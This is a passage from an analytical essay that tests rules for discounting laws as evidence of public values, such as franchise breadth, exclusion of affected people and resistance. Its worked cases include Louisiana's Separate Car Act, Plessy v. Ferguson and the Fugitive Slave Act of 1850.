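The formal version sets the discount weight equal to franchise breadth:

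*w* = *E* / *A*,

where *E* is the number of adults legally entitled to vote for the lawmakers and *A* is the number of adults the law governs. The participation version replaces *E* with the number of people who registered or voted, because a legal right is worth little to someone who can't safely use it.

The comparison version is for laws that burden one group in particular. It divides that group's access to the vote by everyone else's:

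*w* = (*E*₁ / *A*₁) ÷ (*E*₂ / *A*₂),

where 1 marks the burdened group, 2 marks everyone else, and any result above 1 counts as 1. An analyst can calculate it from legal rights or from registration.

The fictional Quay Trading Act, with 6,000 eligible voters among 10,000 adults, has a formal weight of 0.6. If 4,500 of those voters turned out, the participation weight is 0.45. Suppose the Act mainly hurts 500 adults from fishing families outside the guild, and only 100 of them could vote. Their eligibility rate is 20%, compared with 62% for everyone else, so the comparison weight is 0.32. At the threshold of 0.4, only the comparison version flags the Act.

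The formal and participation versions give the same weight to every law a legislature passes in a session, whether it concerns segregation or drainage. The comparison version can distinguish between them, but someone has to decide whom each law burdens.

### Segregation came before disfranchisement

Black men in the South gained the vote during Reconstruction, and many kept using it after federal troops withdrew in 1877, as the historian J. Morgan Kousser (2012) points out. In 1887, Florida passed the first law requiring railroads to separate Black and white passengers, according to American Heritage's *Plessy v. Ferguson* (2025). The table compares the dates of such laws with those of the main measures that took the vote from Black men in the same states.

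| State | Railway segregation required | Main voting restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1887 | 1889 |
| Mississippi | 1888 | 1890 |
| Louisiana | 1890 | 1898 |
| Alabama | 1891 | 1901 |
| Texas | 1891 | 1902 |
| South Carolina | 1898 | 1895 |
| North Carolina | 1899 | 1900 |
| Virginia | 1900 | 1902 |

According to Texapedia, the Texas act of 1889 allowed railroads to segregate but did not require it, though some histories date the state's segregation law to that year. Of these eight states, only South Carolina restricted voting before it segregated the trains. In the other seven, nearly all men could legally vote when the legislature passed the segregation law. The formal version therefore gives those seven states' laws a weight of about 0.5, the same as Ohio's laws in those years.

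Arkansas shows how little the vote could protect a minority. In February 1891 its legislature had 12 Black members, and all but one voted against a railway segregation bill, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Six hundred Black citizens held a protest meeting in Little Rock. The bill still passed the Senate by 26 to 2, as the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Separate Coach Law of 1891* records, and the House by 72 to 12. The Democrats had promised such measures to white farmers who were threatening to join rival parties. Competition for votes thus helped produce the law, even though such competition might be expected to make a law better evidence of what people want.

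### The Separate Car Act of 1890

Louisiana's law required railroads to provide "equal but separate" accommodation for white and Black passengers. Anyone who insisted on sitting in the wrong coach faced a fine of $25 or up to 20 days in jail. Black nurses looking after white children could ride in the white coach.

The people the bill targeted opposed it openly. On 24 May 1890 the legislature received a protest from the American Citizens' Equal Rights Association of Louisiana, an organization of Black citizens. The protest called the bill "unconstitutional, unamerican, unjust, dangerous and against sound public policy." The signatories included P. B. S. Pinchback, who had briefly been governor in the 1870s. The protest appeared in the official journal of the House, so it is clearly evidence from the time of enactment.

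American Heritage counts 16 Black legislators, while *The Case of the Louisiana Traveler* (2012) counts 18. These legislators delayed the segregation bill for a while with help from railroads, which disliked the cost of extra coaches. They also had votes to trade, because the Louisiana Lottery Company needed to override the governor's veto of a bill it wanted. Rodolphe Desdunes, one of the protest's signatories, later wrote that Black members had supplied those votes in return for promises to oppose the segregation bill, and that the other side broke the promises.

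In the Senate debate on 8 July, Henry Demas, a Black Republican, called the bill "the last indignity left for you" in a speech that UL Press' *Plessy v. Ferguson* reprints. He objected partly because it would make educated Black passengers sit with people he considered beneath them. The New Orleans *Times-Democrat* urged senators that day to pass the bill, arguing that whites were as determined as ever to resist social equality. The Senate passed it 23 to 6, and Governor Francis Nicholls signed it on 10 July.

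The Act may have been quite good evidence of what most white Louisianans wanted, and nothing in this record suggests otherwise. But it would be a mistake to read it as evidence of what Louisianans as a whole wanted, because about half of them were Black.

### Scores for 1890 and 1904

Eight years later, Louisiana adopted a new constitution. White Democrats had called a convention "for the express purpose of restoring white rule", according to 64 Parishes, an online encyclopedia of the state. Voters now had to prove that they could read and write or owned enough property, and most also had to pay a poll tax. A "grandfather clause" exempted men from the literacy and property tests if they, their fathers or their grandfathers could have voted at the start of 1867, before Black men in Louisiana gained the vote. Black registration fell from more than 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904, according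 to the Center for History and New Media's *One Vote Less*. The historian C. Vann Woodward's *The Strange Career of Jim Crow* made this comparison famous.

According to census counts, Louisiana had about 250,000 men of voting age in 1890, 120,000 of them Black, and about 325,000 in 1900, 147,000 of them Black. Doubling these totals to include women gives roughly 500,000 adults in 1890 and 650,000 in 1900. The scores below are rough calculations from these figures, not published results. The second column uses the 1900 population.

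| Version of the rule | Separate Car Act, July 1890 | A law passed at the end of 1904 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Participation, by votes cast | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Comparison, by legal right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Comparison, by registration | At least 0.95 | At most 0.03 |

The formal score for 1904 assumes that about 40% of Black men and 80% of white men met the literacy requirement, figures close to the literacy rates of the time. It leaves out the property test, the poll tax and the men who had registered under the grandfather clause. The participation scores use about 189,000 votes in the April 1888 election for governor and about 54,000 in the 1904 presidential election.

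Without a registration count for 1890, the registration comparison uses the 1896 count. Interpolating between censuses gives about 136,000 Black men of voting age that year, so roughly 96% of them were registered. The rate for everyone else could not exceed 100% without fraud, so the weight is at least 0.95. For 1904, the votes cast show that at least 52,500 people who were not Black had registered. That is 30% of white men, compared with 0.9% of Black men, so the weight is at most 0.03.

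A registration rate of 96% is suspiciously high, and the rolls probably included many men who had died or moved away. Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, use Louisiana registration data from the end of Reconstruction to the present. A tester could replace the 1896 figure with their series, though this would not correct for false names on the rolls.

At the threshold of 0.4, the Separate Car Act passes three of the four calculations and narrowly fails the other. All four give it a higher score than a law from 1904. So the franchise rule detects disfranchisement, but the first segregation law was passed before disfranchisement took place. The rule would do better on later Jim Crow statutes, such as the 1902 act that segregated Louisiana's streetcars.

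The comparison by legal right is the most misleading. A law from 1904 passes under it, even though fewer than one in a hundred Black men could then vote in practice, because the 1898 constitution didn't mention race. The United States Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way in *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898) and unanimously upheld Mississippi's literacy test and poll tax because they applied to all voters. Mississippi had registered fewer than 9,000 of its 147,000 Black residents of voting age.

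Even the comparison by registration has a weakness, because the weight it assigns rises when white registration falls. Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century*, an advocacy site's summary of the study by Keele and colleagues, reports that white registration dropped 40% in the two years after the new constitution. Many poor whites never used the grandfather clause. Because the state took the vote from them as well, its treatment of Black voters looks slightly less unequal in this comparison.

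### Fraud, violence and turnout

Legal voting rights are a poor guide to who could vote if armed men stood outside the polling place. An analyst might instead score Southern laws by how freely Black men could vote in practice, but this is difficult, partly because officials did not record votes by race and partly because historians disagree about when Black voting collapsed.

Kousser argued in *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974) that the collapse came mainly from laws such as poll taxes and literacy tests. He thought fraud and violence mattered chiefly because they helped Democrats pass those laws. The political scientist V. O. Key had argued in 1949 that the laws only confirmed what whites had already achieved by other means. If Key was right, Black men had lost much of their power before 1890, and a good measure of voting in practice should flag the Separate Car Act. If Kousser was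 right, they had lost less by then, so such a measure would have less to detect.

Both sides have to infer Black turnout from totals for whole counties. In a simple version of the method, a county's turnout is

*T* = *Bp* + *W*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the Black share of its population, *B* is Black turnout and *W* is white turnout. A line fitted through many counties gives an estimate of *B* at the point where *p* equals 1. The estimate can go wrong if white people vote at different rates in counties with large Black populations.

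Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2012), in *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name*, applied this kind of analysis to Southern elections from 1872 to 1912. In Mississippi in 1876, turnout rose slightly with the Black share of a county's population. By 1888, turnout fell sharply as the Black share rose, and by 1892 the predicted turnout in an all-Black county was almost zero. Jones and colleagues conclude that violence, including lynching, and formal laws both reduced Black voting and reinforced each other. In their view, the laws brought complete disfranchisement forward by about ten to thirteen years but were not the main cause. Jones and Walsh (2024) divide disfranchisement into two stages and associate the first with the larger fall in Black turnout.

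These results suggest that a measure of turnout could flag Mississippi's railway law of 1888, which the formal version does not flag. The November 1888 returns came eight months too late to count as evidence available at enactment, but turnout had probably begun to fall well before then. The method is modern, but it uses census figures and election returns that anyone could have read at the time.

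Louisiana is harder to assess because fraud can raise reported turnout instead of lowering it. Officials reported about 189,000 votes for governor in April 1888 but only about 116,000 for president that November. Using the November figure instead of the April one cuts the participation weight for the Separate Car Act from 0.38 to 0.23. The weight for the whole country that November was about 0.35, so on the April figure Louisiana appears to have had a healthier democracy than the United States as a whole. The most likely explanation is that officials invented many of the votes. The problem was even worse in Texas, which Jones and colleagues left out because recorded turnout was often higher than a county's entire population.

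The party totals are another possible sign of fraud. San Francisco University High School's *Disenfranchisement by the numbers* notes that the Republicans won less than 30% of Louisiana's presidential vote in 1888. About half the state's people were Black, and most Black voters were Republicans. But Governor Nicholls had appointed Black officials in the 1870s and attracted many Black voters to the Democrats, so fraud may not explain all of the shortfall.

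Evidence of violence is easier to interpret. The *Chicago Tribune* had published yearly counts of lynchings since 1882, and in November 1887 white vigilantes killed dozens of Black people during a sugar workers' strike in Thibodaux, Louisiana. An observer in 1890 could have lowered the weight of Louisiana's laws on this evidence alone. But this evidence, like the open-competition test, would have lowered the weight of every law the state passed.

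### Why court approval did not help

Judges upheld the Separate Car Act, even though courts are supposed to protect minorities who lose in the legislature. This is a strong reason for an analyst not to restore weight to a law because it has been upheld.

Black activists in New Orleans formed a committee to challenge the Act and raised money for a test case. Some railroads also opposed the Act and quietly cooperated. On 7 June 1892 Homer Plessy, a shoemaker who described himself as seven-eighths white, sat in a white coach and refused to leave. Louisiana's Supreme Court upheld the Act that year. Its chief justice, Nicholls, had signed the Act as governor, so the court's approval was hardly independent.

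On 18 May 1896, the United States Supreme Court also upheld the Act, by seven votes to one, in *Plessy v. Ferguson*. Justice Henry Billings Brown wrote that segregation had to be reasonable, and that a legislature could consider "the established usages, customs, and traditions of the people" in judging whether it was. He also mentioned the segregated schools Congress had set up in Washington. Brown wrote that if Black passengers felt the Act marked them as inferior, this was only because they chose to see it that way.

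Brown thus relied on the legislature's view of what "the people" wanted, which is what a discounting rule is meant to check. Giving his decision extra weight would count the same evidence twice. His argument is also a problem for the comparison version, because the Act assigned both races to separate coaches. On his reading it burdened neither race, so there would be nothing to compare.

An observer in 1890 had good grounds to reject that reading. The clause about nurses let Black people into the white coach as servants but not as passengers, and the newspaper campaign for the bill was about protecting white women from Black travelers. Harlan, the lone dissenter, wrote that everyone knew the law's purpose was to keep Black people out of white coaches. *A New Ethnology* (2021) adds that the early railway laws, Louisiana's included, treated everyone who was not Black as white, which suggests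 they were designed to isolate Black people rather than keep whites apart from all other races.

Scott (2008), in *Public Rights, Social Equality, and the Conceptual Roots of the Plessy Challenge*, argues that the Court also misdescribed what Plessy wanted. Louisiana's 1868 constitution had guaranteed all citizens the same "civil, political, and public rights", and Plessy's supporters were claiming equal standing in public places. The Court treated this as a demand for "social equality", a phrase opponents used to stir up fears about private intimacy between the races. Plessy's supporters had described the oppression clearly at the time, so Scott rejects the common defense that no judge of the 1890s could have been expected to see it.

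The *Plessy* decision came too late to affect a score for July 1890. But in March 1890 the Supreme Court had upheld Mississippi's railway segregation law against a claim that it interfered with interstate commerce. An analyst who gave credit for court approval could have counted that case, which would have made the score worse.

### Good laws from narrow electorates

The rule also has to avoid flagging admirable laws. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in August 1833, a year after the Reform Act had widened the franchise. Only about 800,000 men could vote, or roughly 7% of adults in the United Kingdom. None of the enslaved people in the colonies, who also numbered about 800,000, could vote for Parliament. The Abolition Act's formal weight is about 0.07, compared with 0.5 for the Separate Car Act, so any threshold that flags the Separate Car Act would flag the Abolition Act too.

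A defender of the rule could reply that the vote in Parliament was weak evidence of what the British public wanted, and that petitions were better evidence. More than a million people signed antislavery petitions in 1833, which was more than could vote. That is a good reason to consult petitions, but it doesn't justify a rule that considers only the franchise.

The Nineteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying the vote on account of sex, has a similar problem. Tennessee completed the amendment's ratification in August 1920. Women there had not been able to vote for the legislators who ratified it, so the formal weight at that stage is at most 0.5, even ignoring the state's poll tax. The Separate Car Act scores the same, so any threshold high enough to flag the Act also flags the amendment.

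This follows from simple arithmetic. If *m* is the share of adults who are men and *s* is the share of men who can vote, then an all-male franchise has a breadth of

*w* = *m* × *s*.

Since *m* is always close to 0.5, excluding women roughly halves the weight of almost every American law before 1920, whether it segregated trains or let married women own property. (Wyoming, where women could vote from 1869, is one of a few exceptions.) The exclusion of women was a serious injustice, but it was too widespread to help an analyst pick out the worst laws. Only *s* distinguishes one law from another, and in Louisiana in 1890 it was close to 1.

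Counting only men would remove this common factor, but it would also raise the formal weight of the Separate Car Act to about 1. Counting women too favors later laws over earlier ones. In 1956, Louisiana banned interracial sports. Women could vote by then, and the state constitution still didn't exclude anyone from voting by race, so the ban's formal weight could be close to 1, about fourteen times that of the act that abolished slavery in most of the British Empire. Yet Keele and colleagues found that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in the parishes that made voters interpret a passage of the constitution. Most of those parishes began doing so between 1955 and 1965.

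The comparison version does better on both reforms. The Slavery Abolition Act mainly burdened slaveholders, who were more likely than other people to be able to vote, so its weight is 1. The Nineteenth Amendment reduced men's share of the electorate, and men could already vote, so its weight is also 1.

But the result for 1833 depends on what counts as a burden. The Act required most of the people it freed to keep working for their former owners, largely unpaid, for up to six years. This was an improvement on slavery but a heavy burden compared with freedom, and the people who bore it had no vote. An analyst who uses freedom as the baseline would therefore give the Act a weight of zero.

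## Exclusion of affected people and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850

The affected-parties rule discounts a law when the people who bear its main burden had no voice in making it. This can happen even when a legislature has a broad electorate, because a law can fall almost entirely on people outside that electorate. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which sent federal officials after people who had escaped from slavery, is the kind of law the rule was meant to discount.

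### From a footnote about milk to a rule

In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk" (skimmed milk mixed with vegetable fat) between states. The Court said judges should normally presume that such economic laws have a rational basis. In the fourth footnote, Justice Harlan Fiske Stone suggested that courts might have to examine a law more closely if prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" blocked the political processes that usually protect minorities.

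John Hart Ely built his theory of judicial review on this footnote in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought courts should leave most value choices to elected politicians but step in when the political process shuts a minority out, or when a majority's representatives keep disadvantaging a minority out of hostility, even if that minority can vote. Ely added that outsiders can be fairly safe without votes if insiders share their fate, which he called virtual representation. For example, a state that taxes visitors and residents at the same rate is unlikely to ruin the visitors, because its own voters would object.

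A more general principle in political philosophy is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defends this principle in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). He argues that it requires giving a say to everyone who might be affected by any possible decision, which on many questions means nearly everybody in the world. His reason is that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it is made, and the result depends partly on who takes part.

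A discounting rule can be less ambitious because it doesn't give anyone a vote. It is based only on a law's main burden, although the analyst has a good deal of discretion in deciding which burden is the main one.

### How it differs from counting voters

Suppose the Quay Trading Act also hurts 700 fishers from a village along the coast, who used to land their catch in the town but could never vote there. Franchise breadth stays at 0.6, because it counts only the adults whom the town governs. The affected-parties rule adds the villagers to the 500 adults from local fishing families outside the guild. Of these 1,200 people, 100 (about 8%) could vote, compared with 62% of everyone else in the town. The affected-parties rule divides the first rate by the second, as the comparison version of the franchise rule does. This gives a weight of 0.13, so the affected-parties rule flags the Act.

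Kolt and colleagues mention that members of the public can have a voice in other ways than voting, such as communicating with legislators, commenting on proposed regulations and serving on juries. If the council had heard the villagers at a public meeting, and the analyst counted a hearing as half a vote, the weight would rise to about 0.6. This seems too generous, since a council could then avoid the flag by holding a meeting and ignoring what the villagers said. But if a hearing earned no credit, the rule would not distinguish a government that listens from one that jails petitioners. Whoever runs the rule has to set the credit in advance.

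### What the Act required

The Constitution already required the return of people who escaped from slavery into another state, and a 1793 law let slaveholders reclaim them through judges and magistrates. Many Northern states then passed laws to protect people accused of having escaped. In *Prigg*, the Supreme Court struck down one of these laws but held that states did not have to help enforce the federal one, and several stopped their officials from helping. Slaveholders wanted a stronger law that federal officers would enforce.

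The *Fugitive Slave Act* has ten sections. The first four gave the job of hearing claims to judges and to federal commissioners, who were minor court officials appointed by judges. A commissioner decided each case "in a summary manner", without a jury.

Under section 5, a marshal who refused to carry out a warrant faced a fine of $1,000. If a prisoner escaped, the marshal owed the claimant the person's full value, whether or not he had helped with the escape. The Senate had voted 22 to 13 for an amendment by James Mason of Virginia on this liability, according to Voteview's *31st Congress > Senate > Vote 243*. Commissioners and the people they appointed could also summon bystanders, and "all good citizens" had to assist when called.

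Section 6 of the Act let a slaveholder or an agent seize a person with or without a warrant and prove the claim with a sworn statement taken in the slaveholder's state. The alleged fugitive could not testify. Once a commissioner issued a certificate, no court could interfere with the removal.

The text of the Act bars the accused person's testimony but not documents or other witnesses. *Fugitive Slave Act*, an analysis from the reference publisher EBSCO, somewhat overstates the restriction by describing the claimant's certificates as the only evidence allowed, so that a free person could not produce papers. Section 10 did let a claimant obtain a record from a court at home, in the accused person's absence, that counted as conclusive proof of the escape and of the duty to serve. The main question left was then whether the prisoner was the person described, and the prisoner, who was best placed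 to answer it, could not testify.

Under Section 7, anyone who hid a fugitive or obstructed an arrest faced up to six months in prison and a fine of up to $1,000, plus $1,000 in damages for each fugitive lost. Under Section 8, the claimant paid the commissioner $10 if he sent the person south and $5 if he released them. Defenders attributed the difference to the extra paperwork, which may be true, but it still gave the commissioner a financial reason to send people south. Section 9 allowed officers to hire as many guards as they needed to prevent a rescue, at federal expense.

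### Votes and absences

The Senate held its only recorded vote on the whole bill on 23 August 1850, and passed it a few days later without recording names. The House voted on 12 September. James Thompson, a Pennsylvania Democrat, spoke in favor of the bill for nearly an hour and then moved to end debate, which left no chance to reply or to offer amendments. In a letter the next day, reproduced as *Congressman Horace Mann, September 13, 1850* (2024), Horace Mann of Massachusetts, who voted no, complained that the majority had driven the bill through "under the gag". President Millard Fillmore signed the bill on 18 September.

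| | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators from slave states | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| Senators from free states | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| House members from slave states | 78 | 0 | At most 13 |
| House members from free states | 31 | 75 | 33 |

The House figures for the free states come from Samuel May's 1856 abolitionist tract, *The Fugitive Slave Law and Its Victims*. AccessGenealogy's *Northern Men Voting Against Law* reproduces its list of names. Some other accounts give 76 votes against the bill. The tract also counts 15 absent Southerners, but the slave states had only 91 seats, so no more than 13 could have been absent.

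Only about a fifth of the free-state members of Congress voted for the Act. If every absent Northerner had voted no and the absent Southerners had stayed away, the House would still have passed the bill by 109 to 108. The Senate would have tied at 27, which would have defeated the bill because the vice presidency was vacant. But several of the absent Northerners supported the bill. Daniel Dickinson of New York spoke for it after missing the vote, and Stephen Douglas of Illinois, who was away on financial business, publicly backed it.

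DeWitt and Schwartz's *Congress, Constituents, and Compromise in Antebellum America* identifies fourteen senators who never voted against any of the six bills that made up the Compromise of 1850. Eight of them missed the vote on the Fugitive Slave Act, which DeWitt and Schwartz consider too many for coincidence. EBSCO leaves open whether the absentees were unable to attend or wanted to avoid a recorded vote. If they were avoiding a recorded vote, they presumably feared their own voters, and the Act would then be weak evidence even of what white Northerners wanted.

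### Seats for people who could not vote

The Constitution's three-fifths clause counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting House seats, so enslaved people added to the power of the states that held them. In 1820 John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, described them in his diary as "persons not to be represented themselves" whose masters enjoyed nearly double representation (quoted in Rosin 2018, *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824*).

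The effect of the three-fifths clause depends on what one compares it with. Marquette University Law School's *What Difference Did the Constitution's Three-Fifths Clause Really Make?* (2013) compares it with a count that included everyone in full, and finds that the clause slightly reduced the South's share of House seats. By its figures, Southern states had about 39% of the population in 1850 and 38% of House seats. But a full count would have given slaveholding states even more seats on behalf of people who couldn't vote. For a rule about whether affected people had a voice, a better comparison is a count that left out people to whom nobody in Congress had to answer.

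Seats in the House of 1850 were apportioned using the 1840 census, which counted about 4.8 million free people and 2.5 million enslaved people in the slave states, and about 9.7 million people in the free states. Under the three-fifths clause, the slave states received 88 of 223 seats. Counting only free people would have given them about 74, or 14 fewer. New states later raised the totals to 91 seats for the slave states and 140 for the free states. Quitt's *The Compromise of 1850* gives these same totals for the opening of the Congress that sat in 1850.

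Fourteen seats were not enough to decide this vote. The bill would still have passed the House by 95 to 89 if the South had lost 14 yes votes and the North had gained 14 no votes. The clause had no direct effect in the Senate, where each state had two members regardless of population. It mattered more on closer House votes. *A Compact for the Good of America?*, from the African American Intellectual History Society, attributes the passage of the Indian Removal Act of 1830 to Southern over-representation. The main victims of that law also had no vote.

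### Scoring the Act in September 1850

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 fell most heavily on Black Americans. Enslaved people who escaped faced being sent back for life, and free Black Northerners could lose their freedom if a claimant misidentified them under oath or lied. White Northerners risked fines and could be called on to help catch people, but they could vote and could avoid most of the penalties by staying out of the way.

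Hardly any Black Americans could vote when the Act passed. The 1840 census, the latest available, counted about 2.9 million Black Americans, 87% of them enslaved. Black men could vote on the same terms as white men only in five New England states, where few Black people lived. New York required Black men, but not white men, to own property worth $250 in order to vote. Perhaps fewer than 10,000 of about 1.4 million Black adults could vote, or 0.7%, compared with about half of other adults. These rates give a weight below 0.02, so the rule flags the Act.

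Counting other kinds of political voice, such as protest, barely changes the weight. On 21 and 22 August 1850, just before the Senate vote, about 2,000 people met in Cazenovia, New York, to protest the bill. Frederick Douglass presided, and several dozen of those present had escaped slavery. The meeting issued an open letter to people still enslaved. Enslaved people in the South could not hold such meetings. Even if an analyst counted the freedom to protest as half a vote for every free Black adult, the weight would be only about 0.13.

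The best-known speech against slavery that year came from Senator William Seward of New York. On 11 March he told the Senate that there was "a higher law than the Constitution". He was speaking mainly about California and the western territories, but he also attacked the return of fugitives, saying that American law made a crime of hospitality to refugees, which the rest of mankind thought a virtue. The speech can't count as a voice for enslaved people, because they had no part in choosing Seward and no way to remove him. It does show that senators had heard the objection. (Seward missed the August vote, reportedly through illness.)

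Senators also had reason to know that free people were in danger. The Supreme Court had decided *Prigg*, the case of Margaret Morgan and her children, only eight years earlier. U.S. Congress' *Proceedings of the United States Senate*, an 1850 pamphlet, covers the fugitive bill alongside the jailing of free Black sailors in Southern ports. On 17 July, Daniel Webster tried to calm such fears by telling the Senate that he had found no false claim in New England, and that nobody in his generation had been returned to slavery from Massachusetts by legal process. By May 1851 he was promising to enforce the Act in all the great cities, but a score for September 1850 can't use that promise or the Northern resistance that followed.

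Two days after signing the Act, Fillmore signed another bill from the same Congress, which banned the slave trade in Washington. A rule based on franchise breadth gives both laws the same weight. The affected-parties rule discounts the ban less, because it mainly burdened dealers and slaveholders, many of whom voted in Maryland and Virginia. Dealers who lived in Washington complicate this, since residents of the capital had no vote in Congress either.

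### The reply that enslaved people were not members

A defender of the Act in 1850 could have accepted all these figures and argued that they did not matter, because lawmakers owe a voice only to members of the political community and enslaved people were not members. Slaveholders also regarded enslaved people as property under the Constitution. Webster did not defend slavery in those terms, but he said in March 1850 that the North was failing in a constitutional duty to return those who escaped.

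This reply has some force as an argument about legal validity, but not as one about evidence of human values, since enslaved people were human beings whatever their legal status. Nor does it cover the free Black men who voted in Massachusetts and whom the Act also put at risk. (The Supreme Court's denial of Black citizenship came in 1857, too late to help the defender here.)

The law of the time didn't consistently treat enslaved people as property. It counted three-fifths of them in the population, and the Act calls them persons. James Madison, defending the three-fifths clause in 1788, pointed out that the law punished enslaved people for violence against others, and so treated them as moral persons.

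A stronger defense would have been that masters spoke for the people they enslaved, as fathers were supposed to speak for wives and children. Ely calls this virtual representation, and it works only when representatives share the fate of the people they represent. Slaveholders in Congress did not, since they would never stand before a commissioner as alleged fugitives. The Act also dealt only with people accused of running away from the masters who claimed to represent them.

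Someone applying the rule must still decide who counts as affected. John C. Calhoun, the South's leading defender of slavery, would have listed different people and given the Act a high weight. A tester can limit this problem by stating the scope before scoring any laws. One such scope, which Douglass could have written in 1850, is "every human being on whom the law imposes a serious burden."

### Groups that the footnote overlooks

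Even a scope that includes everyone can miss people who have votes but little power. Bruce Ackerman argued in "Beyond Carolene Products" (1985) that Stone's footnote identifies the wrong minorities. Its formula made sense when Southern states kept Black citizens from voting, but Ackerman thought that being discrete and insular is often an advantage once a minority can vote. Its members can recognize each other, tend to live and meet together, and can put pressure on anyone who leaves the political work to others.

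Ackerman worried more about groups whose members were hard to identify or dispersed. Gay people in 1985 could often hide their sexuality, and the penalties for being known as gay discouraged them from organizing. Women were easy to identify but spread through every neighborhood and family. Poor people were both hard to identify and dispersed. An affected-parties rule based on the right to vote would give full weight to a modern sodomy law, because the men it threatened could vote. But they could hardly lobby against it without risking arrest.

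Organization doesn't always help a visible minority, though. According to Rodolphe Desdunes, Louisiana's Black legislators made a deal over the Separate Car Act, and their partners broke it. Ackerman's argument assumes that others will deal with a well-organized minority in good faith. Ely's concern about prejudice still applies when they won't.

One way to settle the matter is to measure power by results, as Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed in "Political Powerlessness" (2015). He did so because courts use powerlessness to decide which groups deserve special protection but have never agreed on what it means. Some judges look at a group's size, others at its right to vote, its wealth or its number of officeholders. Stephanopoulos defined a group as relatively powerless if its policy preferences are less likely to become law than those of groups of similar size and type. Under this definition,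 power is a matter of degree and is measured across all issues, not just the ones a group cares about most.

For federal policy, he used a large dataset of survey questions, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, that recorded how different groups felt about proposed changes and whether the government then made them. He estimated how the chance of adoption changed as a group's support rose, holding the comparison group's support constant. For the states, he compared groups' political leanings with each state's policies. At both levels, Black people, women and the poor had less influence than white people, men and people who were not poor.

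These findings support both sides. Black Americans are the standard example of a discrete and insular minority, and they were still relatively powerless decades after the Voting Rights Act. Women and the poor are Ackerman's examples, and women were a majority of the electorate. The estimate for women is somewhat uncertain because men and women agree about most policies, which makes it hard to separate their influence.

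The measure requires polls, which didn't exist in 1850, so it can't score the Fugitive Slave Act, though a historian might count how often Congress granted each group's petitions. For a new law, an analyst could avoid hindsight by using a group's record up to the day of enactment. But the record describes the group's influence in general, not on that particular law, and few surveys have enough respondents to cover small groups.

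### Children, animals and foreigners

Some people affected by a law can't vote anywhere. A careless version of the rule would discount any law whose main subjects lacked a voice, including many laws that protect them. The table compares this version with one that counts only the burdens a law imposes.

| Law | Affected without a vote | Counting every effect | Counting only burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
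| British animal cruelty act, 1822 | Farm animals; most drovers | Flag | Disputed |
| British Factory Act, 1833 | Mill children; most of their parents | Flag | Disputed |
| British act against Brazilian slave ships, 1845 | African captives; Brazilian traders | Flag | Flag |
| Ban on Washington's slave trade, 1850 | People held for sale | Flag | Pass |
| Chinese Exclusion Act, 1882 | Chinese laborers | Flag | Flag |

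The Factory Act barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited the hours of older ones. Children had no say in it, so the careless version of the rule flags it along with the Fugitive Slave Act. Considering who bore the law's burdens fixes this if they fell mainly on mill owners, many of whom could vote after the Reform Act of 1832. But working families also lost wages, and most of the parents could not vote. If the burdens fell mainly on these families, the rule still flags the Factory Act.

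Opponents of child labor laws also denied that the laws protected children. After Congress restricted child labor in 1916, a North Carolina mill worker named Roland Dagenhart sued on behalf of his two sons, who stood to lose work, and won in the Supreme Court. One of the sons later told a reporter that he would have been better off with schooling. He said this in hindsight, but other evidence is available when a law is enacted. Before the Factory Act, a parliamentary committee heard adults describe what mill work had done to them as children. Slaveholders, too, said slavery protected the enslaved. The testimony of people who have lived under an arrangement, or their attempts to escape it, is better evidence than the word of those who profit from it.

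The cruelty act of 1822 let magistrates punish people for beating horses, cattle and sheep. The people it restricted were largely drovers and carters, few of whom could vote, while the gentlemen in Parliament continued to hunt foxes. The politician William Windham had complained of this bias when he opposed an earlier cruelty bill. His complaint was fair, but the rule would discount a law that most people now regard as progress.

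If animals count as affected parties, the rule also flags every statute that licenses a slaughterhouse. Excluding animals because they aren't members of the community would repeat the argument that failed for enslaved people. A better reason to leave them out of this calculation is that its purpose is to estimate what humans value, and a law on slaughterhouses can be good evidence of that even if it is terrible for cattle. With animals excluded, however, the rule can't detect injustice to them.

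Foreigners are human, so the same reasoning includes them. The rule correctly flags the Chinese Exclusion Act, which barred Chinese laborers from entering the United States. The Senate expressed regret for the Act in 2011, and the House did so in 2012. The rule also flags most immigration limits and any tariff that mainly burdens foreign producers, whether or not anyone now objects to them.

A rule that counts only the people a law burdens still discounts the British act of 1845, which let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships. The act's main burden fell on Brazilian traders, who had no vote in Britain. To avoid discounting it, an analyst would have to decide that losing the chance to sell people is not a burden worth counting, which is a judgment about slavery rather than about who had a say in the law.

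## Resistance to a law, from fugitive slave rescues to civil rights

The affected-parties rule depends on who had a say before a law passed, while the resistance rule depends on how people respond to the law. The resistance rule discounts a law when many of the people it governs refuse to obey it, evade it or defy it through their state governments. The theory is that people seldom fight a law that expresses their values. The rule rightly discounts the Fugitive Slave Act, which many Northerners would not help enforce, but it wrongly discounts civil rights laws, which white Southerners resisted at least as hard.

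*Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860* (Wingert 2023) describes an attitude among Northerners that could justify such a rule. Many interpreted the Constitution for themselves instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court, a practice scholars call popular constitutionalism. On that view, a law the public won't accept was never fully the public's law.

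### Measuring resistance

A simple version of the rule sets the weight at

*w* = 1 − *R* / *A*,

where *R* is the number of adults who resist the law and *A* is the number it governs. Suppose 6,500 of the town's 10,000 adults defy the Quay Trading Act by buying fish that outsiders land at night. The Act gets a weight of 0.35, just below the threshold of 0.4.

But those 6,500 people may simply like cheap fish. Every way of counting resistance has some weakness of this kind.

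| Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Noncompliance | People break laws they approve of |
| Contrary state laws | Officials may answer to only some of the people |
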